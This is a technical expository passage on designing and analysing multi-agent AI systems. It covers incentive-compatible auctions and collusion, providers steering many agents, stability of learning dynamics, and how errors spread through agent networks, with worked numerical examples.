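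The basic theorem also assumes that the same agents play the same game throughout. *No-Regret Learning in Bayesian Games* (2015) extends it to agents whose valuations change at random from round to round. When a supplier replaces an agent's model, the agent's record of low regret has to start again.

### Payments that make honest reports pay

The charge on B worked because the designer knew how both services slow down and what an hour was worth to each agent. Often only the agents, or the people they work for, know this, so the designer has to ask them. Much of mechanism design is about making it in their interest to answer honestly. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) formally defines a mechanism as a set of messages for each agent to choose from and a function that turns everyone's messages into an outcome. If the message is a report of the agent's private information,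 the mechanism is incentive compatible in dominant strategies when an honest report leaves each agent at least as well off as any other report, whatever the others say.

William Vickrey's second-price auction, published in 1961, has this property. Bids are sealed, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If three agents bid honestly for an hour on a server that is worth 10 to the first, 8 to the second and 5 to the third, the first agent wins, pays 8 and gains 2.

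Whatever the highest rival bid is, the first agent can't do better than bid 10, the item's value to it. If the highest rival bid is 8, any bid above 8 wins at a price of 8, and any bid below 8 gives up a gain of 2. If the highest rival bid is 12, the agent can win only by bidding more than 12, and it would then pay 12 for something worth 10. Its own bid determines whether it wins, but not what it pays. If winners paid their own bids, the agent would want to bid just over 8 in the first case, and it would have to guess what the others were about to bid.

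The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves completed by 1973, extends the idea to many items. Agents report what each possible outcome is worth to them, the designer picks the outcome with the highest total, and each agent pays for the harm its presence does to the rest:

payment = (best total the others could get without this agent) − (total the others get with it)

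With one item, VCG is the second-price rule. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures, gives an example with two items. One bidder values a single item at 10 and both at 20. Its rival values one at 8 and has no use for a second. In an auction where prices rise until the rival drops out, the first bidder pays 8 for each item and gains 4. If it pretends to want only one, each bidder gets an item almost free and the first gains about 10. Under VCG, the first bidder gets both items and pays 8, the value its rival loses by getting neither. It gains 12, so it no longer gains by hiding its demand, and both items go to the bidder that values them most.

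Running a separate second-price auction for each item does not achieve this. In 1990, New Zealand's government ran such auctions in parallel to sell ten nearly identical television licences. A bidder who wanted one licence had to choose between gambling on a single auction and bidding low in several, at the risk of winning too many. The sale was projected to raise $250 million but raised only $36 million. In one auction, the winner bid $100,000 and paid the second-highest bid, which was $6.

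VCG can be impractical because an agent may have to report a value for every bundle, and ten items make 1,023 bundles. Simple parallel auctions avoid this, and the smoothness argument limits how much value they lose. If extra items bring diminishing returns and nobody bids more for a set of items than it is worth to them, parallel second-price auctions deliver at least half the maximum total value, both at equilibrium and under low-regret learning. The bound doesn't cover revenue, so the seller could still do as badly as in New Zealand's sale. There may be no useful bound when items are worth more together than apart, as a processor and the data to run on it might be. The lectures report a proof that every simple auction can then have an equilibrium with an arbitrarily small fraction of the possible value.

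All of this relies on payments. If agents have no budgets and can only rank or vote on options, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) explains that no reasonable rule for choosing among three or more alternatives makes honesty the best policy in general, unless one participant dictates the result. A company that lets its agents vote among several plans therefore can't count on honest votes, however carefully it designs the ballot.

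### Stable values, understood rules and no side agreements

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, argues that VCG assumes each agent has a single fixed valuation to report, while a language model's valuation shifts with its prompt. Suppose an agent values the server hour at 10 when its instructions stress urgency and at 6 when they stress economy, and a rival bids 8. The agent bids honestly in both cases, but it wins under the first wording and loses under the second. The second wording wastes 2 in value if the hour is really worth 10 to the agent's user, and the first wastes 2 if it is worth 6.

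Guo also claims to prove that such an agent can do strictly better by misreporting, but the proof reverses the sign of the VCG payment. With the standard payment, the agent's best choice is still to report honestly whatever valuation it holds at that moment. The mechanism's weakness is that it maximises the total of values that may not be the users' own.

Agents also have to recognise that honesty is safe. People often misbid in second-price auctions even though honest bidding is their best strategy. Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof if it meets a stricter standard that makes the safety of honesty easier to see. At any point where an agent might abandon the honest strategy, the worst result of keeping to it must be at least as good as the best result of abandoning it. A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. An agent that values the item at 10 might bid 10, lose and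 gain nothing, or it might bid 9, win at a price of zero and gain 10. These two outcomes assume different rival bids, and an agent that overlooks this may be misled by the comparison.

An auction in which the price climbs and bidders only decide whether to stay passes the test. An agent that values the item at 10 gains nothing if it leaves at 7, and it can't lose by staying until the price reaches 10. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found that four older language models bid closer to their valuations in this format than in sealed-bid auctions. This doesn't settle the larger question of how far language models respond to incentives as the theory predicts.

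The guarantees protect only against one agent acting alone. In the server auction, the agent with a value of 8 loses anyway, but if it agrees to stay out, the winner pays 5 instead of 8 and the two can split the saving.

VCG can fail much more badly when agents collude. Suppose one buyer values two servers together at 100 and a single one at nothing, while two other agents value one server each at 10. If everyone reports honestly, the first buyer gets both servers. If the other two each claim a value of 100, they win, because 200 exceeds 100. Each pays the total reported value the others would have had without it, which is 100, minus the value they get with it, which is also 100, so it pays nothing. The total true value falls from 100 to 20. An agent that exaggerated alone would win but pay 90 for a server it values at 10. But a single owner with two accounts can make both false claims without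 anyone else's agreement. Where agents are easy to create, the designer has to verify who owns each one before relying on VCG.

### When the models' providers are the players

An agreement may also be unnecessary when two agents take advice from the same model. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case mathematically. It assumes that a few providers each advise a large population of clients, who meet at random in many separate instances of the same game. Clients follow their provider's instructions, and each provider wants the best average result for its own clients. The providers therefore play a game among themselves through the instructions they give.

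The paper's first result is that new equilibria can appear only when a provider advises more than one role in the same interaction, such as both buyer and seller. If every provider advises clients in only one role, the equilibria are the same as if the clients decided for themselves.

In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, two clients who cooperate might get −2 each, two who defect −4 each, and a defector facing a cooperator 0 while the cooperator gets −5. Clients deciding for themselves all defect. If instead one provider advises 90% of the clients in each role and another advises 10%, then at the only equilibrium the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly face each other, and the small one tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients average −2.3 and the small one's average −0.4, both better than the −4 they would get by deciding for themselves.

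Being larger doesn't always hurt a provider. In a game that rewards being in the majority, the larger provider's clients do better, and Shaki and colleagues construct another game in which a middle-sized provider does best.

Similar reasoning applies to the two services, although there all the clients share one game. Suppose k equal providers each minimise their own clients' average wait. Each provider considers the delay that one more client on B causes its other clients there, so it sends fewer clients to B than independent agents would. The share of clients on B settles at k/(k + 1). The table also shows the effect of the charge, assuming that providers count it as a cost to their clients.

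| Equal-sized providers | Share on B, no charge | Average wait, no charge (hours) | Average wait, charge of 0.5 (hours) | Charge that restores the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A single provider running all the agents finds the best split without any charge, and imposing the charge that was right for independent agents makes the split worse. With two providers, that charge doesn't change the average wait. The designer can't set the charge correctly by studying the agents alone, because the right charge depends on how many providers run them and how large each provider is.

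Cooperation within a provider's population helps with congestion but is harmful when the clients are supposed to compete. If one provider advises the bidders who value the server hour at 10 and 8, it can save the first bidder 3 by telling the second to stay out, which costs the second nothing. A ban on messages between bidders would not prevent this, because the two never communicate. Shaki and colleagues cite online advertising as an existing example. A few buying platforms place bids for most advertisers, and one platform may act for several advertisers who are eligible for the same slot.

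Whether this changes who should be governed depends on whether a provider advises several parties to the same transaction, and whether it steers its clients as a group. The first is likely to be common when many users rely on few models, and a regulator could check for it. On the second, Shaki and colleagues say that today's models are typically optimised to be useful to each user individually, and they present their work as describing a possible future rather than current deployments. Where a model does serve each user separately, the ordinary incentives apply, and the companies that deploy the agents are still the right parties to charge or fine. The provider still matters in that case, because copies of a model that make the same choices can crowd a service without any strategy to do so, and only the provider may be able to make them choose differently.

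Where both conditions hold, some rules have to bind the provider. The most obvious is a duty to keep its advice to competing bidders separate, which no single bidder could enforce. A rule that covered only the largest providers would leave out the one that defects in the prisoner's dilemma example. The omission does little harm there, since the average payoff over all clients is −2.11, compared with −2 if everyone cooperated. In other games a small provider might do more harm. The model also leaves out clients' ability to switch providers or ignore advice.

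Repetition makes the outcome harder to predict. Shaki and colleagues prove a version of game theory's folk theorem, showing that if providers care enough about the future, they can sustain, at least approximately, almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on it. These outcomes include cooperation between rivals, but also rivals keeping their clients' bids low, and the theorem doesn't predict which will arise.

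The hard part of the proof is identifying which provider broke an arrangement, because providers see how clients behaved overall but not who advised whom. The solution puts one provider at a time under review and has it make unannounced test moves. If the total disturbance is larger than that provider could have caused alone, the others know that someone else is deviating, and the review moves on. A regulator could get the same information much more simply by requiring every agent to record which provider's model it used for each transaction.

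## When adapting agents settle and when they do not

Agents have no reason to leave an equilibrium once they reach it, but they may never reach one if they keep adjusting to one another. Control theory has the oldest tools for telling whether a system of interacting parts will settle. Researchers in learning in games study the same question for agents that adapt to each other's choices.

### Feedback and loop gain

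In a feedback loop, such as the price rule for shared capacity, a system's output affects its later input. A system is stable if the effects of a small disturbance die away, and unstable if they grow. The loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks in one trip around the loop.

Stable parts can form an unstable whole. Suppose two agents each have an error, meaning the distance between some quantity they control and its correct value. Each agent on its own halves its error at every step. Once connected, each also picks up a fraction k of the other's error:

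new e₁ = 0.5e₁ + k·e₂

new e₂ = 0.5e₂ + k·e₁

If both errors start at 1, each step multiplies them by 0.5 + k. They shrink by 10% a step when k = 0.4, but at k = 0.6 they grow by 10% a step and pass 100 after 49 steps. The system becomes unstable once k exceeds 0.5, and no test of either agent alone would show this. A joint test could also miss it if the errors start at 1 and −1, because each step then multiplies them by 0.5 − k, and at k = 0.6 they shrink in size by 90% a step.

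More connections lower the limit. If each of n agents picks up a fraction k of every other agent's error, the factor is 0.5 + (n − 1)k, and 11 agents are stable only if k is below 0.05. For other networks with equally strong two-way links, the factor uses the spectral radius instead of n − 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the connection matrix. When every agent has the same number of neighbours, it equals that number, so a thousand agents in a ring, with two neighbours each, are stable for any k below 0.25.

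### Two ways to prove stability

One proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step until the system comes to rest. In the two-agent example, let V be the larger of the two errors, ignoring sign. Neither new error can exceed (0.5 + k)V, so V keeps falling if k is below 0.5. The argument still works if k varies from step to step, provided it never rises above some fixed value less than 0.5. However, the proof requires knowing how every part updates, and there is no general recipe for finding a suitable function.

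The small-gain theorem requires less information. Each part has a gain, the largest possible ratio of output size to input size. If the product of the gains around the loop is below 1, the loop is stable. In the example, a steady input of 1 builds up to an error of 2, and the agent passes on k times that error, so its gain is 2k. The other gain is also 2k, so their product is 4k², which is below 1 when k is below 0.5.

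The theorem suits systems whose parts have separate owners, since each owner can report one number without revealing how its agent works. But it can underestimate the limit on k, because gains don't include signs. If the second agent picked up −k times the first one's error instead of +k, the true limit would be about 0.87, but the theorem would still guarantee stability only below 0.5.

### Cycles that averages conceal

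In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses heads with probability 1/2.

Suppose both players learn by multiplicative weights. Each player keeps a weight for heads and one for tails, and plays each with probability proportional to its weight. After every round, the player multiplies each weight by e^(0.5 × payoff), where the payoff is what that choice would have earned on average against the other player's current probabilities. The first player starts with a 0.6 probability of heads and the second with 0.5. The table gives the starting point and the rounds at which the first player's probability of heads reverses direction.

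| Round | First player's probability of heads | Average so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 23 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| 34 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

The swings widen until the player alternates between almost always choosing heads and almost always choosing tails. With infinitely small steps, the two players would circle the equilibrium at a fixed distance, but each finite step lands slightly outside the circle, and smaller steps only slow the outward movement. If x and y are the two players' probabilities of choosing heads, the product x(1 − x)y(1 − y) is largest at the equilibrium and falls in every round, so play always moves away from it.

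The averages still approach 0.5. The logarithm of the second player's odds tracks the running total of how far the first player has favoured heads or tails. That total grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of rounds, so the first player's average bias shrinks. Convergence can be slow, and the second player's average is still 0.57 at round 34. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) cites a series of proofs that averages can converge while play diverges, repeats or becomes chaotic.

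A cycle can lengthen waits even when the average split is ideal. In the earlier example, service A takes 1 hour, and service B takes x hours and carries the ideal charge of 0.5. If every agent multiplies its odds of choosing B by e^(11 × hours saved by choosing B, counting the charge) after each round, the share on B alternates between about 90% and 10%. Its average is 50%, the split the charge was meant to produce, but the average wait is 0.91 hours instead of 0.75. With a factor below 8 instead of 11, the agents would settle at the best split.

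*Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) proves that a large and diverse population with strongly aligned interests can become chaotic when its members learn at the same time. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that agents in such games eventually stop switching, because in that proof they switch one at a time. In the chaotic case everyone does worse, yet the time average of the population's behaviour converges. Because the average hides the variation, a designer has to record how much behaviour varies from round to round. A daily average of share prices would barely have shown the flash crash of May 2010, when American shares plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour.

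### What the impossibility theorems exclude

Other learning rules do converge in matching pennies, but no uncoupled rule is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A rule is uncoupled if each player knows its own payoffs and can see what the others are doing, but does not know their payoffs. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that this holds even when every game has only one Nash equilibrium.

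In one example, three players are arranged in a circle. Each has two options and gains by choosing differently from the next player. At the only equilibrium, all three choose each option half the time. If the first player instead chooses one option with probability 0.51 while the others stay at 0.5, a slight change to the third player's payoffs would make this position the equilibrium. A rule that always converges must therefore keep the first player still there. But the first player doesn't know the third player's payoffs, so it must also stay still in the original game, where 0.51 is not the equilibrium. The same argument applies to the other two players. Since no player directly corrects its own error, the eigenvalues that describe small movements around the equilibrium add up to zero. Stability would require all of them to have negative real parts, which is impossible if they add up to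 zero.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that respond only to the current state. It excludes a guarantee of convergence in every game in a family, but these rules can still converge in particular games. Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules converge in two-player zero-sum and potential games. Some also reach correlated equilibria in general. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal, such as a traffic light, recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring it. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that some coordination must come from either the learning rule or the kind of equilibrium.

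Agents can also settle if they use some randomness and a little memory. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a rule that needs only the last two rounds. If every agent made the same choice in the second round as in the first, an agent whose choice was its best reply to the others repeats it. Otherwise it chooses at random. Play eventually stops at an equilibrium in which no agent randomises, whenever one exists. Memory of one round is not enough to guarantee this. But the search can be very slow. With 20 agents, two options each and one equilibrium, the agents must hit the right combination by chance twice in a row, which takes about a trillion rounds, or roughly 35,000 years at one round a second.

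In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) showed that in some games, no deterministic, continuous rule that never moves players away from an equilibrium can make them converge to equilibrium from every starting point, even if they know each other's payoffs. They defined convergence by a Lyapunov function that has the same value at all connected equilibria. Their example is a two-player game in which each player has three options and the equilibria form a closed loop. If every path led to that loop, the rule would in effect shrink the whole space of strategies onto it, which is impossible because the loop has a hole and the space does not.

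The example is degenerate because it depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs. In nondegenerate games, which include almost all games, a rule that moves directly toward one chosen equilibrium does converge, but someone has to find that equilibrium first. Milionis and colleagues extended the impossibility result to approximate equilibria, in which each player may fall short of its best payoff by up to about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. That version still holds if the payoffs change slightly, but it assumes that play comes to rest at every approximate equilibrium and nowhere else. Neither version covers rules that involve randomness.

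Papadimitriou and Piliouras, who helped prove the theorem, now think the main obstacle is computation. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), they and Biggar conjecture that no rule can both converge in every game and be quick to compute at each step unless there is a fast algorithm for finding Nash equilibria, which most computer scientists doubt. They confirmed versions of this for two families of rules and gave reasons why the general conjecture may be hard to prove.

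### More players and more connections

These theorems cover what can happen in some game, not how often learning fails to settle. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Farmer and Galla, 2018) studies that frequency in games whose payoffs are drawn at random and then held fixed. Each player scores every option by what it would have earned, with older results counting less, and favours the options with high scores. The two settings that matter are how fast old results fade (α) and how strongly choices follow the scores (β).

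When different players' payoffs are unrelated and each player has very many options, learning settles at a single point only if α/β exceeds √(e(p − 1)). Here α is how fast players forget, β is how strongly they respond to what they have learned, p is the number of players and e is about 2.718. The threshold is about 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred, so as players are added, they have to forget faster or respond less strongly for learning to settle.

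Below the threshold, the outcome depends on how far players' interests conflict. When their payoffs are opposed, Sanders and colleagues mostly found chaos, in which play follows fixed rules but tiny initial differences make it unpredictable later. When payoffs are aligned, play settles at one of many points, depending on where it began. Adding players therefore makes chaos more common in competitive games and makes the outcome of cooperative games depend more on the starting point. The simulations had at most five players, and the five-player games gave each player only four options, so the claim about large groups rests on the calculation. In all these games, each player's payoff depended on what every other player did.

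Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, replaced that last assumption with a network in which agents play only against their neighbours. The agents use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the highest estimate. The exploration rate T sets how random the choice is, like the noise level in the logit rule. If every link carries the same game, all starting points lead to one equilibrium whenever

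T > δ × spectral radius

Here δ measures how far the payoffs of two linked agents are from cancelling out. It is zero in a zero-sum game, so in this continuous-time model any amount of exploration would stop the cycles in matching pennies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the agents to settle. It resembles the condition for the two agents with errors, with exploration damping disturbances and the network amplifying them.

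One of the games in their experiments, a variant of rock-paper-scissors, has δ = 0.2. A ring of 100 agents playing it is sure to settle if T exceeds 0.4. If all 100 agents play against each other, T must exceed 19.8 for the same guarantee. More exploration also moves the equilibrium further from a Nash equilibrium, so a designer who adds exploration to make the system stable also makes the agents' choices worse.

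Part of the difference arises because the model adds up an agent's payoffs over its neighbours, so more neighbours also mean higher stakes. If an agent received the average instead, a fully connected group would need no more exploration than a ring. A designer who can't remove links may be able to scale down the payoff from each link.

For networks with random links, Leonte and colleagues replaced the spectral radius with an upper limit that holds with high probability and depends mainly on the expected number of neighbours. Their theorems for these networks omit δ, although the basic result requires it. This matters because δ is 2 in another game they tested. The limit is also loose in sparse networks. With 150 agents and a 5% chance of each link, the limit with δ = 0.2 included gives a required exploration rate of about 4.9 at 95% confidence, but simulated agents settled at rates below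 2.0. When each pair had a 75% chance of a link, as few as 25 agents could fail to settle. The same pattern appeared when payoffs differed from link to link, a case the proof does not cover.

### Long-run averages and ergodicity

Agents that choose at random never settle on fixed behaviour, but their average behaviour over the long run may still be predictable. A system is ergodic if that average doesn't depend on the system's starting state.

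Suppose a group of agents shares a notes file. On the first day an agent picks service A or B at random and records the choice, and every later agent follows the note, so the group uses one service for ever. Across many groups, A's average share is 50%, but no single group uses A half the time. Now suppose there is a 1% chance each day that an agent ignores the note, picks again at random and records the new choice. The system is now ergodic, so in the long run each group uses each service half the time. But a group changes service only once every 200 days on average, so a 30-day trial would usually show only one service.

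*humancompatible.interconnect* (Nazarov, Quinn and colleagues, 2025) presents open-source software that tests for ergodicity when an AI system sends signals to many agents and later receives a filtered total of their responses. One condition it uses, contraction on average, compares two copies of the system that are in different states and receive the same random update. If the distance between them shrinks on average by at least a fixed factor, whatever the two states, the system is ergodic. Single updates may still push the copies apart. In the two-agent example, if k is 0.8 in a quarter of steps and 0.2 in the rest, the distance can grow by up to 30% in the first kind of step but shrinks by at least 30% in the second, so on average it is multiplied by at most 0.85.

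If agents have a finite number of states and the system can get from any state to any other, a stable long-run distribution exists. If the system can also make every such move in the same fixed number of steps, it approaches that distribution from any starting state.

The software estimates the contraction factor by simulation, using response functions and probabilities that the user supplies. An estimate below 1 is good evidence that the condition holds but not proof, because it must hold for every pair of states and the simulation may have missed the worst pair. The model also assumes that the agents don't communicate, except in response to the system's signals. Nazarov and colleagues name scale as the main limitation. For neural networks, the methods with a known margin of error handle only hundreds of layers with hundreds of units each, and the methods that handle larger networks have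 no known margin of error.

### Language-model agents and model replacement

Language-model agents do not meet the assumptions of most of these theorems. They choose at random and can carry a long memory in their context, so the theorems about deterministic rules do not prove that they will fail to settle. The convergence results don't cover them either, because nobody has shown that a language model updates its choices as a Q-learner does. These theorems are more useful as a list of things to measure, including how strongly one agent's output changes another's, how many neighbours each agent has and how widely behaviour swings.

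The small-gain theorem is hard to apply to the model itself because changing one word in a message can reverse a decision, so the ratio of output to input has no useful upper limit. A designer can sometimes impose a limit outside the model. If agents adjust prices or order sizes, an ordinary program can pass on only a fraction of each requested change, which lowers k whatever the model does. This works for numbers, but a program has no comparable way to scale down an argument in a message.

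Replacing a model can destabilise a system even if every version is stable on its own. Suppose both agents still halve their own errors. Under the old version, the first agent also picks up twice the second agent's error, while the second picks up nothing. Under the new version, the roles are reversed. With either version alone, errors may rise at first but then die away. If the operator alternates between versions at every step, as could happen when a gradual rollout splits requests between them, the errors grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. If each version runs for at least five steps before the next change, the errors die away.

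Both versions would pass if tested separately. The operator can instead look for a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every version. If there is one, no order of replacement can make the system unstable. Otherwise, the operator can wait long enough between changes for disturbances to fade, but this requires an estimate of how quickly they do.

Replacement also makes long-run averages less useful to an operator. An operator must observe the agents with the shared notes file for several hundred days to measure their true average. If the supplier changes the model every three months, no version will run long enough.

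## How failures spread through networks and how they coincide

An error can spread between agents much like an infection. One agent accepts a false claim or a harmful instruction and repeats it to its neighbours, who may repeat it in turn. Designers can use models of disease and computer viruses to test whether a small error will die out. Agents that share a flaw can also fail together without any contact. Cutting links between agents doesn't prevent these shared failures, so preventing them requires different tools.

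### When a small error dies out

In the standard model, an agent is either in error or not. At each step, an agent in error passes the error to each neighbour with probability β and recovers with probability δ. It can fall into the same error again later. Let pᵢ be the chance that agent i is in error. Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks*, use this equation:

new pᵢ = 1 − [1 − (1 − δ)pᵢ] × (product of 1 − βpⱼ over all neighbours j)

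The square bracket is the chance that agent i is not still in error from the previous step. The product is the chance that no neighbour passes the error on. While errors are rare, products of two small probabilities hardly matter, which leaves:

new pᵢ ≈ (1 − δ)pᵢ + β × (sum of the neighbours' pⱼ)

This has the same form as the earlier example of agents that pick up part of each other's errors. Each step multiplies the fastest-growing pattern of errors by 1 − δ + βλ, where λ is the spectral radius of the network. A small error therefore grows if

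β × λ > δ

Suppose there are 17 agents, with β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3. The error grows if the spectral radius exceeds 3.

| Arrangement | Links | Most links on one agent | Spectral radius | Growth factor per step | Small error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 17 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 | Dies out |
| Star | 16 | 16 | 4 | 1.1 | Grows |
| Fully connected | 136 | 16 | 16 | 2.3 | Grows |

The star has one link fewer than the ring but twice its spectral radius, because the hub can pass an error to every other agent. According to the full equation, the hub ends up in error about 45% of the time and the other agents about 13%. In the fully connected group, every agent is in error about 93% of the time.

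The equation treats agents' states as independent, although neighbours tend to be in error together. The result for the ring still holds, because the sum of the chances of several events is never less than the chance that at least one happens, so the true pᵢ can't exceed the right side of the second formula. Below the threshold, the error therefore dies out whether or not the states are independent.

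Above the threshold, the calculation is less reliable. Cantwell and Moore (2025), in *Threshold and quasi-stationary distribution for the SIS model on networks*, consider a random network in which every node has three neighbours. The simple formula gives a threshold of 1/3 for β/δ. A standard correction for correlation between neighbours raises it to 1/2, and simulation results still differ appreciably from that. An outbreak in a finite network also eventually ends by chance, although the time this takes grows exponentially with the network's size. With only 17 agents and a growth factor of 1.1, the star could be free of error much sooner than the equation suggests.

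The result changes again when correction is permanent. In *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié studied a version in which each infected computer has one round to infect its neighbours and is then immune, for example because someone has patched it. If β × λ is below 1, the outbreak stays small, but a value above 1 doesn't guarantee a large outbreak. On a long ring with β = 0.6, β × λ is 1.2, yet one infected computer leads to an average of only four infections in total, including itself. The infection can spread only from one computer to the next in each direction, and it soon fails to pass on.

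Restarting an agent is a weaker remedy than fixing whatever made it accept an error, because a restarted agent can be misled by the same message again.

### Errors that need several sources

In the infection model, each contact has a separate chance of passing on the error. *Impact of directionality and correlation on contagion* calls this simple contagion and contrasts it with complex contagion, in which an agent changes only after enough exposures. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each agent adopts a new state once the share of its neighbours that have adopted it reaches the agent's threshold, and it never switches back.

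Suppose the 17 agents each have a threshold of 18%. On the ring, each agent has two neighbours, so one neighbour in error is 50% of them, and a single error spreads to every agent. In the fully connected group, one agent in error is only 6% of each other agent's neighbours, so the error doesn't spread. In the star, an error spreads to every agent if it starts at the hub, but doesn't spread if it starts anywhere else. The ring is therefore the most dangerous of the three arrangements in this case, although it is the safest under simple contagion.

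More links protect an agent here because each neighbour counts for less. In a fully connected group, however, three agents in error at once would make up 18.75% of every other agent's neighbours, enough to spread the error to the whole group.

In large random networks with the same 18% threshold, a single error can cause a very large cascade only if agents have between about one and six neighbours on average. With fewer, the network is too fragmented for the error to spread far, and with more, too few agents will change their state because of one neighbour. Just inside the upper limit, large cascades are rare but enormous. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 agents with an average of 6.14 neighbours. One cascade took over the entire system and the rest stayed small. At that rate, a designer who ran only 500 trials would have about a 60% chance of seeing no large cascade.

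Cascades occur over a wider range of conditions when agents' thresholds vary more, because the most easily persuaded agents start them. But the network becomes less vulnerable to a random error when agents vary more in how many links they have, because the agents that one neighbour can sway have few links through which to pass the error on.

The right model depends on the error. A hidden instruction in a message may need to reach an agent only once to take effect, whereas a doubtful factual claim may need support from several sources before an agent accepts it. Only experiments with language-model agents can show how well either model describes their behavior.

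### Random interactions and shared losses

Ecologists faced a similar question about size. May (1972), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable*, analysed systems whose parts interact at random. Suppose a system has S parts, any two of which interact with probability C. The strengths of the interactions vary around zero with standard deviation σ, and each part on its own returns to normal at rate d. Jacquet (2016) states May's condition for stability as:

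σ × √(S × C) < d

Allesina and Tang (2012) explain the condition using the system's eigenvalues. In a large system, the eigenvalues fill a circle of radius σ√(SC) centred at −d. Disturbances die away only if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so the whole circle must lie to the left of zero.

With 100 agents, C = 0.1, σ = 0.2 and d = 1, the left side is 0.63 and the system is stable. With 400 agents and the other values unchanged, it rises to 1.26 and the system is unstable. But S × C is roughly the number of partners per agent, so if each agent keeps about ten partners, the left side stays at about 0.63 however many agents join.

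The square root appears because random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel. If every agent had ten partners that all pushed it the same way with strength 0.2, the relevant number would be 10 × 0.2 = 2, and even the smaller system would be unstable. Copies of one model that share a bias are closer to this case than to May's.

Allesina and Tang also found that predator–prey pairs, in which one species benefits from the other and harms it, are stabilising, while mutualism and competition are destabilising. When interaction strengths are normally distributed, predator–prey pairing raises the limit on σ√(SC) by a factor of about 2.75. An agent that writes code and a reviewer that objects more as the writer takes more risks might resemble a predator–prey pair, and two agents that keep agreeing with each other might resemble mutualism. This is only an analogy, and nobody has measured these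 strengths for a real group of agents. As Jacquet notes, complex ecosystems such as tropical forests and coral reefs are common, so a system with the right structure can persist where a random one might not.

Links sometimes spread a loss thinly enough for everyone to survive it. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) found that dense links between banks that owe one another money protect against small losses but spread large ones. In a simplified example, eleven agents each hold a reserve of 10, and one fails to pay its debts to the others.

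If the unpaid debt is 35 and all the agents are linked, each of the other ten loses 3.5 and survives. If the agents form a ring in which each owes money only to the next, the first creditor loses 35, absorbs 10 and passes on 25. That creditor and the next two fail, and the fourth absorbs the remaining 5.

If the unpaid debt is 120, each of the ten creditors in the fully linked group loses 12, and they all fail. Splitting the agents into two separate groups, of six and five, limits the failures to the five creditors in the failing agent's group. But that group's reserves absorb only 50, so creditors outside the network, such as depositors, lose 70, compared with 20 in the fully linked case. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, weak links between groups likewise push more of a large loss onto outside creditors.

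### Limits on connections, barriers and hubs

The spectral radius lies between the average and the largest number of links per agent (*Spectral properties of complex networks*, 2018). A cap of two links per agent therefore keeps β × λ at or below 0.2 in the 17-agent example, under the recovery rate of 0.3. Capping the average at two would not achieve this, because the agents in the star already average fewer than two links.

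Barriers between groups also raise the threshold. Hoang and Nguyen prove that if an error can persist in one group on its own, it can persist in the whole network. An error can also persist in the whole network when it couldn't persist in any group alone, so testing groups separately can miss the danger. Hoang and Nguyen studied physical contacts among 369 residents of Haslemere, an English town, divided into eight communities. The whole network's threshold for β/δ was about 0.16, but the lowest threshold for a community on its own was 0.20. Between those values, the connected communities would sustain an infection that each would clear if isolated. The researchers also ran the model at a rate of 0.296, too low for an infection to persist in two of the communities on their own, but both stayed infected because of their links to the others.

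These simulations used the same equation as the theory, so they illustrate the theorem but are not independent evidence for it. The gain from barriers is also fairly modest in Haslemere, where complete separation raises the threshold by about a quarter and the densest communities could still sustain an infection above 0.20.

In the star, monitoring the hub is unusually effective. An error dies out if the hub's recovery rate multiplied by the rate shared by the other agents exceeds 16 × β², which is 0.16 when β = 0.1. An operator could raise all 17 agents' recovery rates above 0.4, or leave the others at 0.3 and raise only the hub's above 0.53. Leaving the hub at 0.3 would mean raising the other sixteen agents' rates above 0.53 to get the same result. In Draief and colleagues' model with β = 0.1, an error that starts at the hub affects 2.6 agents on average, compared with 1.25 if it starts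 elsewhere.

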